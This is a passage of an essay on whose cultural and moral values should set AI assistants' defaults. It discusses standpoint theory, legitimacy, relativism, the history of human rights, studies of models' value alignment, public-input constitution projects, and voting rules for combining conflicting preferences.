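A better reply is that agreement among designers, like agreement among raters with similar backgrounds, is weak evidence that a value is correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that people with the designers' education would endorse a value 95 percent of the time if it were correct and 90 percent of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought the value was 50 percent likely to be correct should move only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent, on learning that a designer endorses it. Asking ten of the designer's colleagues would add little, since the same education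 explains all their answers. If instead three traditions that developed separately all endorsed the value, and each was twice as likely to endorse it if it were correct, the probability would rise from 50 percent to 2³/(2³ + 1), or about 89 percent.

This calculation assumes that values can be correct and that the traditions are independent, though after centuries of trade and empire they rarely are. Still, it suggests that a developer should respond to a value's origin by discounting its staff's agreement and looking for support from people who had no reason to share the staff's assumptions.

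### The argument from epistemic advantage

1. People who live under a system see harms that its makers miss.
2. Designers build assistants for many people whose lives they don't share, so they miss some of the harm that their defaults do.
3. When the two groups disagree about a default, the people who see the harm should have more say.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many limited claims of this kind are uncontroversial, such as the claim that mechanics know better than car owners what is wrong with a car. Standpoint theorists make a bolder claim about people in subordinate positions, though Harding calls starting from their lives a necessary but not sufficient condition for maximising objectivity.

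The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, explained where the advantage might come from in *The Project of Feminist Epistemology* (1989). Subordinate people have to understand the dominant group's practices as well as their own, while members of the dominant group can manage by understanding only their own. Similarly, a user who keeps having to explain her family to an AI assistant may learn what assumptions are built into it, while its designers can go on knowing nothing about her family.

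The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this "double vision" can give people an advantage "under certain circumstances", but knowing two ways of life doesn't guarantee that someone will use one to criticise the other. Narayan notes that people may instead keep the two contexts apart, like men who are Westernised at work and traditional at home, or may feel at home in neither.

Susan Hekman, a political scientist, objected in *Truth and Method* (1997) that standpoint theorists claim to get a more objective account by starting from oppressed women's lives but never show why. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, raised a related problem in 1993. Women occupy many social positions, so one needs a theory of society to decide which of them gives the best view. But according to standpoint theory, a theory of society must itself be justified from a good standpoint, so nobody can identify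 the best standpoint without already relying on one.

According to the encyclopedia, several leading standpoint theorists responded to Hekman's criticism by retreating from general claims of privilege to claims of practical advantage. Wylie's test, which judges a position by the claims people reach from it, also meets Hekman's criticism. No claim can meet every standard to the highest degree, so researchers must decide which standards matter most for a particular problem. But they don't need to decide in advance which group is privileged, because they can compare what each group gets right.

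A developer could ask its staff and a group of women who have lived with strict in-laws to read a hundred answers about family quarrels and mark the ones they expect to cause harm. It could then follow up with the people who received those answers to see which group predicted the harm better. If the women did, they would have shown an advantage that doesn't depend on any theory of oppression.

Someone still has to decide what counts as harm, however, so Longino's problem remains on a smaller scale. A follow-up survey will favour one group if it counts every estrangement as harm, and the other if it counts every sacrificed career. The argument therefore gives developers a stronger reason to ask affected people what a default does to them than to let those people decide which outcomes are good.

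### Can a model see from everywhere?

If nobody can certify a human standpoint, a developer might hope to do without one. Neuman (2026) suggests in *Justice After Identity* that a language model could make this possible. The American political philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know their class, race, sex or religion. People can't actually forget these things, but a model has no class or sex to forget, so it might approach impartiality by combining the identities in its training text instead of removing them.

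Neuman presents this as a hypothesis and lists rival explanations for a model that sounds impartial. The model might be averaging its training text, reproducing the outlook of educated English-speaking professionals, or using the inclusive language that its later training rewarded. To distinguish these, Neuman would give a model the same dilemma with no assigned identity, with an identity such as "rich" or "poor", and from behind a veil of ignorance. Some dilemmas would involve invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model couldn't rely on what people usually write about familiar ones. According to the abstract, the paper includes data comparing models with people, but the draft contains only the proposal.

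Existing evidence favours the rival explanations. Models' survey answers fall within a narrow range, and fine-tuning can narrow the range of places they mention. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others. A model can't combine everyone's values fairly if it is wrong about what many people value.

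Even perfect knowledge of everyone's position wouldn't settle which principle to follow, because choosing a principle requires a further value. Neuman cites the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that a veil of ignorance can lead to utilitarianism, which Rawls rejected. Suppose policy A gives three equally large groups 10, 10 and 2 units of welfare, and policy B gives them 7, 7 and 5. Someone with an equal chance of belonging to each group can expect 7.3 units under A and 6.3 under B, so Harsanyi's chooser takes A. Rawls's chooser has the same information but takes B, because the worst-off group gets 5 units instead of 2.

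Murray-Rust and colleagues reply to Neuman that a model's output reflects a particular standpoint, because every layer of its development adds to that standpoint. They also think people already give models too much credit, which is a reason not to present one as the voice of humanity.

Neuman considers models impartial partly because they have nothing to gain or lose from a policy. But if people learn about harm by living with it, having nothing to lose also limits what a model can understand. Neuman acknowledges that models have no experience of hunger or humiliation, and gives them only an advisory role. A model can't make an arrangement legitimate by recommending it, because authority has to remain with accountable institutions and the people affected.

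### The argument from legitimacy

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, makes legitimacy central in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel thinks that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, and that finding the true moral theory wouldn't be enough. One can reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Reasonable people disagree about values and will continue to do so.
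2. Whoever sets the defaults of a widely used assistant has power over its users.
3. Even someone with correct values should not exercise such power without a justification that the people affected can accept.
4. "Our values are correct" is not such a justification, because accepting it would require people to give up their own view first.

Being right may not be enough. For example, a doctor may be right that a patient needs a blood transfusion, but she still isn't allowed to give one to a competent adult who refuses it.

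An assistant differs from a doctor with a needle because users can ignore its advice or stop using it. This difference matters most for advice that users recognize as advice, and less for defaults they don't notice. It also matters less if a few companies supply most assistants, or if a school chooses one for its pupils.

A stronger objection is that the demand for justification is itself Western and academic. It owes a lot to Rawls, who taught at Harvard, and many people have thought that a true religion or a wise ruler doesn't need the consent of the governed. But a Western origin doesn't refute the demand, for the reasons given above. Anyone who complains that Silicon Valley is *imposing* its values already relies on something like this demand, because without it they could complain only that the wrong people are imposing their values.

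The hardest problem is deciding what "can accept" means. If it means that everyone actually agrees, one stubborn person could veto any default. If it means that reasonable people would agree, somebody has to decide who is reasonable, and a Western academic may well find other Western academics the most reasonable. Gabriel considers several ways to reach fair principles, including looking for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights, but how to choose among them is a separate question.

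This is the strongest of the four arguments, but it doesn't count against Western values in particular. It would apply just as well to a company in Jakarta that made deference to elders the default for teenagers in Texas.

### The argument from relativism

A relativist may argue that "right" can only mean "right according to some culture". On this view, Western values are not valid in Indonesia, so it is wrong for American companies to export them there.

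In *Morality* (1972), the English philosopher Bernard Williams showed that relativism can't support the claim that it is wrong to impose one culture's values on another. That claim uses "wrong" in a sense that applies to everyone, which relativism rules out. If values are valid only within a culture, then so is tolerance. A culture that approves of converting outsiders does nothing wrong by its own standards, and on this view no other standards apply to it. If the culture of Silicon Valley approves of spreading its values, critics can't use relativism to show that doing so is wrong.

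Some relativists, such as David Wong in *Moral Relativity* (1984), have a better argument for tolerance. Wong combines relativism with a principle that people should not interfere with others unless they can justify the interference to them. The support for tolerance comes from that principle, which is close to Gabriel's. Someone who thinks that some values are valid everywhere can accept it too.

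A relativist also has to say which culture counts. Two regions of India can differ about as much as the United States and Japan do, and neighbours in one village may disagree about whether a widow should remarry. Calling a value "valid in Indian culture" doesn't resolve a dispute between people who disagree about what Indian culture should be.

### Are human rights a Western value?

In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked the United Nations how a declaration of human rights could be more than a statement of Western European and American values. People from outside the West helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. P. C. Chang of China was vice-chair of the drafting commission, and Charles Malik of Lebanon was its rapporteur. Chang wanted the first article to reflect *ren*, a Confucian idea of fellow feeling, and a faint trace of it remains in the word "conscience".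 He also helped keep God and nature out of that article so that people with different beliefs could accept it. Hansa Mehta of India objected to the phrase "all men are born free and equal", and the final text has "all human beings".

The Declaration may still have a Western standpoint. Chang had a doctorate from Columbia and Malik one from Harvard, and Mehta had studied in England. Most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule and had no vote. Of the 58 member states in 1948, 48 voted in favour, none voted against and eight abstained, including South Africa, the Soviet Union and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia objected to the provisions on marriage and the right to change one's religion, but Egypt, Iraq and Syria voted in favour.

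In the 1990s, some Asian leaders defended authoritarian government by saying that Asians value order and discipline over liberty. Amartya Sen replied in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia is too large and varied to have one set of values. He pointed to the Indian emperor Ashoka, who promoted tolerance in the third century BC, and to Akbar, who defended religious freedom in India while the Inquisition was active in Europe. He added that Plato and Augustine were no more committed to liberty than Confucius was, and that the idea of freedom for *everyone* is recent in the West too.

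Sen's examples refute the claim that human rights are alien to Asia. They don't show that most Asians endorse such rights, because anyone who searches a large tradition will find support for almost anything, including hierarchy. The Declaration's history shows that people from several traditions could support one text for different reasons, which is the kind of agreement Gabriel is looking for. We can't tell from that history whether the people who had no vote would have agreed.

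### Do less Western models respect human rights less?

If Western values and support for human rights tend to go together in models, making a model less Western could weaken that support. Zhou and colleagues tested this by giving five models questions from the World Values Survey. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers resembled the model's, then compared that ranking with rankings of the countries on each letter of WEIRD. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation for "Western" was 0.28 for GPT-3.5, 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.23 for Llama-3. It was lower for Qwen, a Chinese model, at 0.14, and for BLOOM, whose training text covered 46 languages, at 0.11.

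Three models then assessed each answer against the articles of the Universal Declaration and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of these assessors judged that it violated an article. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that counted as violations, and lists the models from most to least Western by the correlations above.

| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
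|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models less aligned with WEIRD values, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce outputs violating human rights, especially on gender and equality. These figures match how far Qwen and BLOOM trail GPT-4 on the Universal Declaration, by 2.1 and 3.7 percentage points respectively. The survey's subjects, as listed, total 279 questions, so if each question counts once, the larger gap is about ten answers.

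The conclusion that Western-leaning models did better depends heavily on the comparison with GPT-4, which did best. Zhou and colleagues identify GPT-3.5 as the most WEIRD-aligned of the five models, but its score on the Universal Declaration is nearly the same as Qwen's, and BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 on all three regional charters. On average, BLOOM and Qwen had 1.3 points more violations of the Universal Declaration than the other three models, but 1.4 points fewer of the Southeast Asian charter.

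The individual answers are just as mixed. BLOOM and Llama-3 agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, that men should provide for the family, and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility.

The measure is also less independent than it should be. GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM assessed answers that included their own. For "Democratic", Zhou and colleagues used a political rights score from Freedom House, an American organisation. The Universal Declaration includes political rights, so a model that resembles countries with strong political rights has a built-in advantage. Someone who considers the Declaration Western will also not be surprised if Western-leaning models do well on it. The regional charters partly answer that criticism, and the disadvantage of BLOOM and Qwen shrinks or reverses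 on them, but those charters share most of the Declaration's principles.

A more basic problem is what counted as a violation. Asked in a survey how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the assessors marked this as a violation of political rights. But a model that reports an abuse hasn't endorsed it. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of 150 answers by hand and found the assessors 91 percent accurate. But if about 14 percent of those answers were violations, an assessor that marked none of them as violations would have been 86 percent accurate.

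The human answers support the warning better. In New Zealand, 91 percent of respondents said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent in Tajikistan. A developer who simply matched a model to each country's average answers would build that difference into the model. Zhou and colleagues suggest putting human rights principles into a model's constitution, though they expect this to only partly resolve the tension.

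### Ethics that start from relationships

National averages are a poor guide to what non-Western ethics has to offer, because an average is not a moral theory. In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that AI developers commonly treat a person as a self-contained individual whose behaviour shows his values. She uses the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's account of Balinese cockfights, where a man may bet a large part of his yearly income on a bird that looks certain to lose. He does this to support his allies and protect his standing among them. An outsider might think him reckless, because the bet reveals his values only to someone who understands those relationships.

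Schmer-Galunder overstates the case in claiming that AI datasets contain no relational ideas of the person. Models could explain the social side of *malu* when asked, so they had learned it from their training data. But a developer could make such ideas more prominent in a model's defaults, and philosophers have worked out versions that are precise enough to use.

*Ubuntu* is a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), Thaddeus Metz interprets it to mean that an act is right if it produces harmony and reduces discord. For Metz, harmony requires people to identify with one another and care about one another's good. An adviser who followed this principle would hesitate to recommend that the friend in Indonesia cut off his family. But if his family bullies him into silence, it lacks the goodwill that harmony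 requires. Critics worry that communities will use the ideal to enforce conformity. Metz's requirement of goodwill only partly protects against this, since bullies often believe they mean well.

Confucian role ethics, which Roger Ames set out in a 2011 book of that name, treats people as made up of their roles, such as daughter, teacher and neighbour. An adviser using this approach would ask what a good son would do. A good son does not always obey, because the *Classic of Filial Piety* requires him to protest when his father is about to do wrong. The main objection is that the traditional roles were unequal, above all for wives. Defenders reply that roles can change, but then they need a standard for judging which changes are improvements.

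Metz and Ames are both North American professors. If a Western academic origin were enough to discredit an idea, it would discredit their own accounts as well as the one they criticise.

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac (2020) argue in *Decolonial AI* that the industry repeats colonial patterns, for example when companies test products on people in poorer countries or rely on their cheap labour to label data. They propose that developers examine their own assumptions, that people at the margins should teach those at the centre as well as learn from them, and that affected communities should have political influence over the technology. Their proposals fit the arguments from advantage and legitimacy well. But *Decolonial AI* is a programme for changing who has power more than a theory of right action, and it doesn't tell an assistant what to advise when members of a community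 disagree. Two of the three also worked at DeepMind, so the programme began partly inside the industry it criticises.

### When correcting for culture conflicts with correcting for gender

Suppose a married woman asks an assistant what to do about a job offer that her husband opposes. In her country, 66 percent of men and 54 percent of women believe that a wife needs her husband's permission to work. If the country has equal numbers of men and women, 60 percent of the population supports the rule. These figures are invented, but the gap between men and women is about the size that researchers have found for care.

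A developer who corrects for culture would let the national majority set the default, and the assistant would advise her to respect her husband's decision. Correcting for gender as well would not change the default, because the 60 percent figure already counts women equally. Even a vote among women alone would uphold the rule. Yet the rule restricts only women, and 46 percent of them reject it, so the conflict is over whether a majority can settle the rule for all the women it binds.

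The rule's defenders may say that women who reject it have picked up Western ideas. Narayan answers this charge in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), tracing her own feminism to what she saw of her mother's life in India. Begum Shaista Ikramullah of Pakistan supported the Universal Declaration's article on equal rights in marriage, partly as a defence against child marriage and forced marriage. Even if some women did get their ideas from abroad, that wouldn't make the ideas wrong.

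The argument from advantage supports asking women how the rule harms them, but some women who live under it support it. They may have good reasons, such as a husband who does his part faithfully, or they may have learned to want what they can get. Susan Moller Okin's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) warns that older women often help enforce such rules on younger ones, so a developer who consults only respected older women may miss the people the rule hurts most. But a developer who dismisses every woman who supports the rule is again certifying one standpoint as correct.

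Legitimacy is the clearest guide here. The rule isn't justified to this woman just because others accept it, and the designers aren't entitled to push her into a confrontation because they believe in equality, when she would bear the consequences. The assistant should not treat the rule as her duty or assume that she rejects it. It could tell her what the law allows, how other women in her position have handled the problem, which relative might persuade her husband, and what she would risk by defying him. If she says she wants his agreement, it should help her get it.

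This still favours her having the final say, which is a value with a partly Western history. The best reason for it is that it lets more women live by their own convictions. A woman who accepts the rule can still follow it after reading such a reply, but an assistant that takes the rule for granted gives no help to a woman who rejects it. The majority will still have a complaint, because a custom like this depends on most people treating it as beyond question, and an assistant that presents it as one option among several may weaken it even for couples who were content with it.

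## Who should choose the defaults, and how should conflicting answers be combined?

Somebody has to settle such questions, though an AI company may have no right to settle them for everyone. The candidates range from the individual user to the user's national government. Each has a good claim to decide, but also a typical way of deciding badly.

### Users, majorities and shared principles

The individual user knows her own family and has to live with the result. There is also evidence that no single set of defaults would suit everyone. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening question, and the participant rated every reply. Among Americans, even the most successful model had the top-rated reply only 45 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent expected by chance.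 Some of its losses probably reflect one weak answer more than a clash of values.

Users can only replace the defaults they notice, and many may not want a model fitted to their values. PRISM's participants rated the importance of value alignment at 54 out of 100 on average, with wide disagreement, compared with 86 to 89 for qualities such as factual accuracy and helpfulness. A model that gives users what they like may also just flatter them. Its answers can affect other people too, such as the brother of a man who wants to hear that his brother was in the wrong.

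The majority of the user's society could decide instead. People who live together share laws, schools and expectations, so advice that fits local custom is more likely to work. But this fails people the custom hurts, such as a wife whose neighbours think she needs permission to work. It also assumes more agreement than most countries have. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey for Meta of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in which traditional and secular answers each had substantial support in every country.

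A company with users almost everywhere could consult people worldwide, so that those in its home market don't decide for everyone else. It would then have to choose how to weight their answers. If every person counts equally, India and China have more than a third of the votes. If every country counts equally, the 10,000 or so people of Tuvalu have as much say as 1.4 billion Indians. Weighting by the number of users favours places that are already rich and connected.

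Gabriel considers using principles that many traditions accept for different reasons. This avoids outvoting anybody, but the principles are vague. An Indonesian uncle and a Californian therapist can both agree that people should care for their families and for themselves, but that doesn't settle whether a man should stop speaking to his brother. People can also disagree while using the same words, as did the PRISM respondents who asked for truthfulness.

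### What people would want on reflection

All these candidates are based on what people want now, and people can be misinformed or short-sighted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed a way round this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Suppose a man wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked but wouldn't get him the diamond.

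Yudkowsky wanted a future AI, far more capable than people, to apply the same idea to humanity. It would work out what everyone alive would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act only where those wishes agree. It would need less agreement to stop an action than to require one.

Extrapolation would in principle let people outgrow their mistakes. If the powerful people of 1800 had instead built their actual values into a permanent system, they might have preserved slavery. Extrapolation would also give the AI's programmers no more say than anyone else.

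Nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, and choosing its conditions also requires value judgments. An academic would naturally choose knowing more and thinking faster as improvements, while a monk might say that prayer and obedience improve a person more. Yudkowsky allows people's wishes to govern how the AI extrapolates them, but the AI needs an initial procedure to find out what those wishes are.

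Yudkowsky was not writing about chatbots, and a developer who borrowed his idea today could defend almost any default by claiming that users would accept it on reflection, which users couldn't check. He uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The greater the distance, the less the result meets the demand for a justification that people can accept. A more modest version would give people information and time to discuss a question before asking for their answer.

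### Companies, governments and communities

Developers could keep choosing the defaults themselves but publish their reasons. They know what their models can do, and they can correct mistakes quickly. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticise its approach. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar case for written constitutions, arguing that the public can debate a list of principles more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

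But someone who reads the reasons and rejects them still has no vote. In a survey of 51,993 Americans published by Anthropic (2026), only 15 percent said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Twenty percent trusted the federal government, 20 percent trusted international bodies, and 43 percent trusted independent experts. The question covered AI in general rather than defaults in particular, but on these figures a company can't settle the matter by handing it to a body that most Americans trust, because none in the survey had the trust of a majority.

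Governments can compel companies to act, and voters can remove some governments. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites people to overthrow the state and require precautions against discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex or age. In 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued test requirements under which a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by making the model avoid politics altogether. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

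President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued instructions in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The order doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, though a company may not want to maintain two versions of a model.

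The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to keep out, so its demand for neutrality rests on a view about which ideology is the problem. The Chinese rules don't claim neutrality, do much more to protect the state from criticism, and apply to ordinary users. The weakness of both is that officials who set an assistant's defaults are choosing how it will talk about the officials themselves when users ask about politics.

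If communities ran separate models, each could choose its own defaults. Te Hiku Media's Māori models are the clearest example. But most communities can't afford to build a model from scratch, and one that adapts an American model may inherit American defaults. Communities also have dissenters, and a young woman who disagrees with the elders running her community's model needs to be able to use a different one.

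### What happened when researchers asked people

Developers have mostly combined these approaches by asking some of the public and then deciding for themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, let 1,002 American adults write rules for a model. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers first supplied 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution, and the participants contributed 1,127. The researchers then removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

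Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.7225.

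*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The process is stricter than that, because a statement with 51 percent support in both groups would score only 0.26. But the groups consist of people who voted alike, and a religious or ethnic minority doesn't necessarily get a group of its own. Suppose that 50 of the 386 people in the smaller group belonged to a small religion and rejected a statement that everyone else accepted. The statement would score 336/386 × 1, or 0.87, and would go into the constitution over the objection of every member of that religion.

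Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own constitution. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its rules. Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for people with disabilities, to Claude 3's constitution.

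OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise in which the company kept more control. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 prompts. For each prompt they ranked four answers, three written to cover different opinions and one from GPT-4o. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

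The 80 percent figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears. The ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even where the written rules did not require it. Participants also never saw the rules or the changes that OpenAI drew from their answers. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of these changes, postponed some and rejected others. OpenAI said it did not simply follow the participants because they judged single answers without considering risks such as mass political persuasion. That is a fair reason, but the company still decided which preferences counted.

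Zhang and colleagues found that models' answers in English reflect a narrow range of values, which limits people's choices before any vote. They showed people three answers to everyday requests, written to differ in their values, along with the default answer of Meta's Llama model. Then they had 21 models answer the same requests. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they covered only 41 percent of the range of people's preference scores. That figure is not the share of people who liked the answers. The main analysis left out cases where people chose Llama's default, which may make the mismatch look larger. In Hindi, some models' answers were more traditional.

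Raters can't express a preference for an answer they never see, however carefully the developer recruits them. A rater usually compares up to four answers, and on average, a set of four from one model contained a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time. If the answers were independent, each would have about a 4 percent chance of being traditional, and a rater would have to read about 23 to have a 60 percent chance of seeing a traditional one.

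Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy. When they asked one model for four answers representing "diverse values", a traditional answer appeared 60 percent of the time. They then trained models towards each kind of value, using a model as the judge. Models trained on ordinary sets of answers hardly changed, but those trained on the more varied sets beat the originals in about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

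In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when some people choose for others. They repeatedly drew small panels from their British and American participants, let each panel's ratings pick a model, and measured how well it suited other people. The models picked by panels of men suited everyone else less well than those picked by mixed panels. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to pick models that suited Americans as a whole better than those picked by representative panels, but non-white Americans were worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the white panels.

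| Project | Participants | Who chose the questions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Participants, whom the researchers steered towards values and controversy | Nothing directly; a public dataset |
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 Americans | Researchers at first, then participants | An experimental model, and later a principle for Claude |
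| Collective alignment, by OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Some wording and principles in the Model Spec |
| Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 people in five countries | Researchers and participants | A public dataset |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale | PRISM's 1,500 participants | PRISM's researchers | Nothing directly; an analysis of what people asked for |

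Letting people answer in their own words doesn't by itself show which defaults they want. By Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's count, only one of PRISM's 1,500 participants asked for respect for elders, and only one for autonomy. People thought of accuracy, manners and safety. A specification based on these replies would require a model to be correct and polite to the friend in Indonesia, but its advice about his family would depend on the training text. To learn what people want in such cases, somebody has to describe the cases to them, and that person's standpoint affects the result.

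Anthropic's survey is newer and far larger than these projects, but it can't fill this gap either, because it asked Americans about their hopes, fears and trust. The company has also interviewed 81,000 Claude users around the world, but users are a poor substitute for the public, since people who dislike an assistant's values may have stopped using it.

Many others were missing. PRISM and OpenAI required English. Huang and colleagues excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, and they could not balance their sample by race because the recruitment company didn't track it. Community Alignment included nobody from Africa or East Asia. None of the projects set out to hear from people who never use an assistant but are affected by its answers, such as the relatives ChatGPT suggested cutting off.

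### Four ways to combine the same answers

Even a perfect survey doesn't settle how to combine the answers. Take groups A and B again, where group A is 15 percent of the population but 90 percent of the sample. Let X be the default that an adult's own wishes come before his parents'. Suppose 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B favour X, and everyone else favours the opposite default.

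| Rule | Result | People who get the default they favour |
|---|---|---|
| Count respondents | X, with 66 percent | 36 percent |
| Weight by population | The opposite of X, with 64 percent | 64 percent |
| Require a majority in each group | Neither | – |
| Follow each group's own majority | X for group A, the opposite for group B | 70 percent |

Counting respondents has few advantages besides being easy, but developers do it whenever they pool ratings without weighting them. The other three rules have serious defenders.

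Weighting by population treats every person as equal, but it also lets group B decide for group A, where only 30 percent of people get what they favour. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a small people should have to live by a large neighbour's customs when the majority favours them.

Requiring a majority in each group protects the smaller one, but here it produces no default, because group B blocks X and group A blocks its opposite. Under Huang and colleagues' formula, X would score 0.7 × 0.3 and its opposite 0.3 × 0.7, which both equal 0.21, far below the formula's cut-off. The model will still answer questions about family quarrels, and without a rule its answers will reflect its training text and its raters' judgments. A veto therefore tends to preserve whatever the model already does, which in current models is probably closer to X.

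Following each group's own majority satisfies the most people, 70 percent in both groups. It requires the model to know which group a user belongs to. If the model guesses from a name or a language and gets a share *e* of users in each group wrong, then

share satisfied = 0.7 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × e = 0.7 − 0.4e

This falls to 64 percent when *e*, the share of users the model misplaces, is 0.15. Above that, a single default for everyone does better. Even with perfect guesses, 30 percent of each group get a default they reject, and they may resent it more when it comes with an assumption about people like them. The rule also works poorly for a family in which the father belongs to group B but his daughter has friends in group A and shares their opinions.

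With a third option, the same preferences can produce different winners depending on how the developer counts them. Suppose 40 percent of people would put the adult's own wishes first, 35 percent would put the family first, and 25 percent would have the model ask. Suppose also that everyone in the two larger groups ranks asking second. If the developer counts only first choices, the adult's wishes win. In a series of two-way votes, asking wins, because it beats the adult's wishes by 60 to 40 and the family by 65 to 35. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of conditions that most people find reasonable, including that no single person dictates the result.

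Mathematics can show what each rule does, but choosing one means deciding whether persons or groups have the stronger claim, and how much a minority should have to put up with. People's backgrounds shape their answers. A political scientist in Boston may regard one person, one vote as the neutral starting point. Many Indonesians grow up with the ideal of *musyawarah*, deliberation that continues until everyone can accept the outcome, and may think it crude to settle a family matter by a show of hands. That ideal has its own dangers. President Suharto's government praised consensus while it suppressed opposition, and people can mistake silence for agreement in a meeting where juniors defer to seniors.

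If people vote on which rule to use, the result still depends on how their votes are counted. If groups A and B vote as one population, B can choose population weighting and then win under it. If each group has a veto over the choice of rule, A can block that. A developer can still rule out some methods, such as counting whoever responded, because hardly anyone would defend them without knowing which side they would be on. It can also publish the result under several rules. If a default wins under all of them, the choice of rule matters little, but if it wins under only one, critics can see that the rule decided the result.

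### When a model can avoid choosing

A model might avoid choosing between conflicting values by asking the user questions, presenting several views or declining to judge. Among PRISM's participants, 18 percent objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users' opinions, and some asked for clarifying questions or several viewpoints.

A model can usually ask when the user knows the answer, has time to give it, and would be badly served by a wrong guess. Suppose a question takes every user one minute and an unsuitable answer wastes five. If the default suits 64 percent of users, guessing wastes 0.36 × 5, or 1.8 minutes on average, so asking is better. If the default suits 95 percent, guessing wastes only 0.25 minutes on average, and the developer will be tempted never to ask. But then the same 5 percent of users lose five minutes every time, and they have to keep explaining themselves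 to a system that suits everyone else.

Asking the user a question can also be badly timed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the reply to affirm their faith, and others would want a secular one. A grieving person may find it cold if the model first asks about their religion. Sympathy that suits either kind of user is probably the best first reply, though a believer may notice that it doesn't mention God.

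Presenting several views works best when the user is deciding what to think and the main positions are well known, as with the ethics of eating meat. The model still has to choose which views to include, in what order, and how favourably to describe them. Giving three views on whether a wife should obey her husband treats the question as open, and both a feminist and a traditional cleric may object to that.

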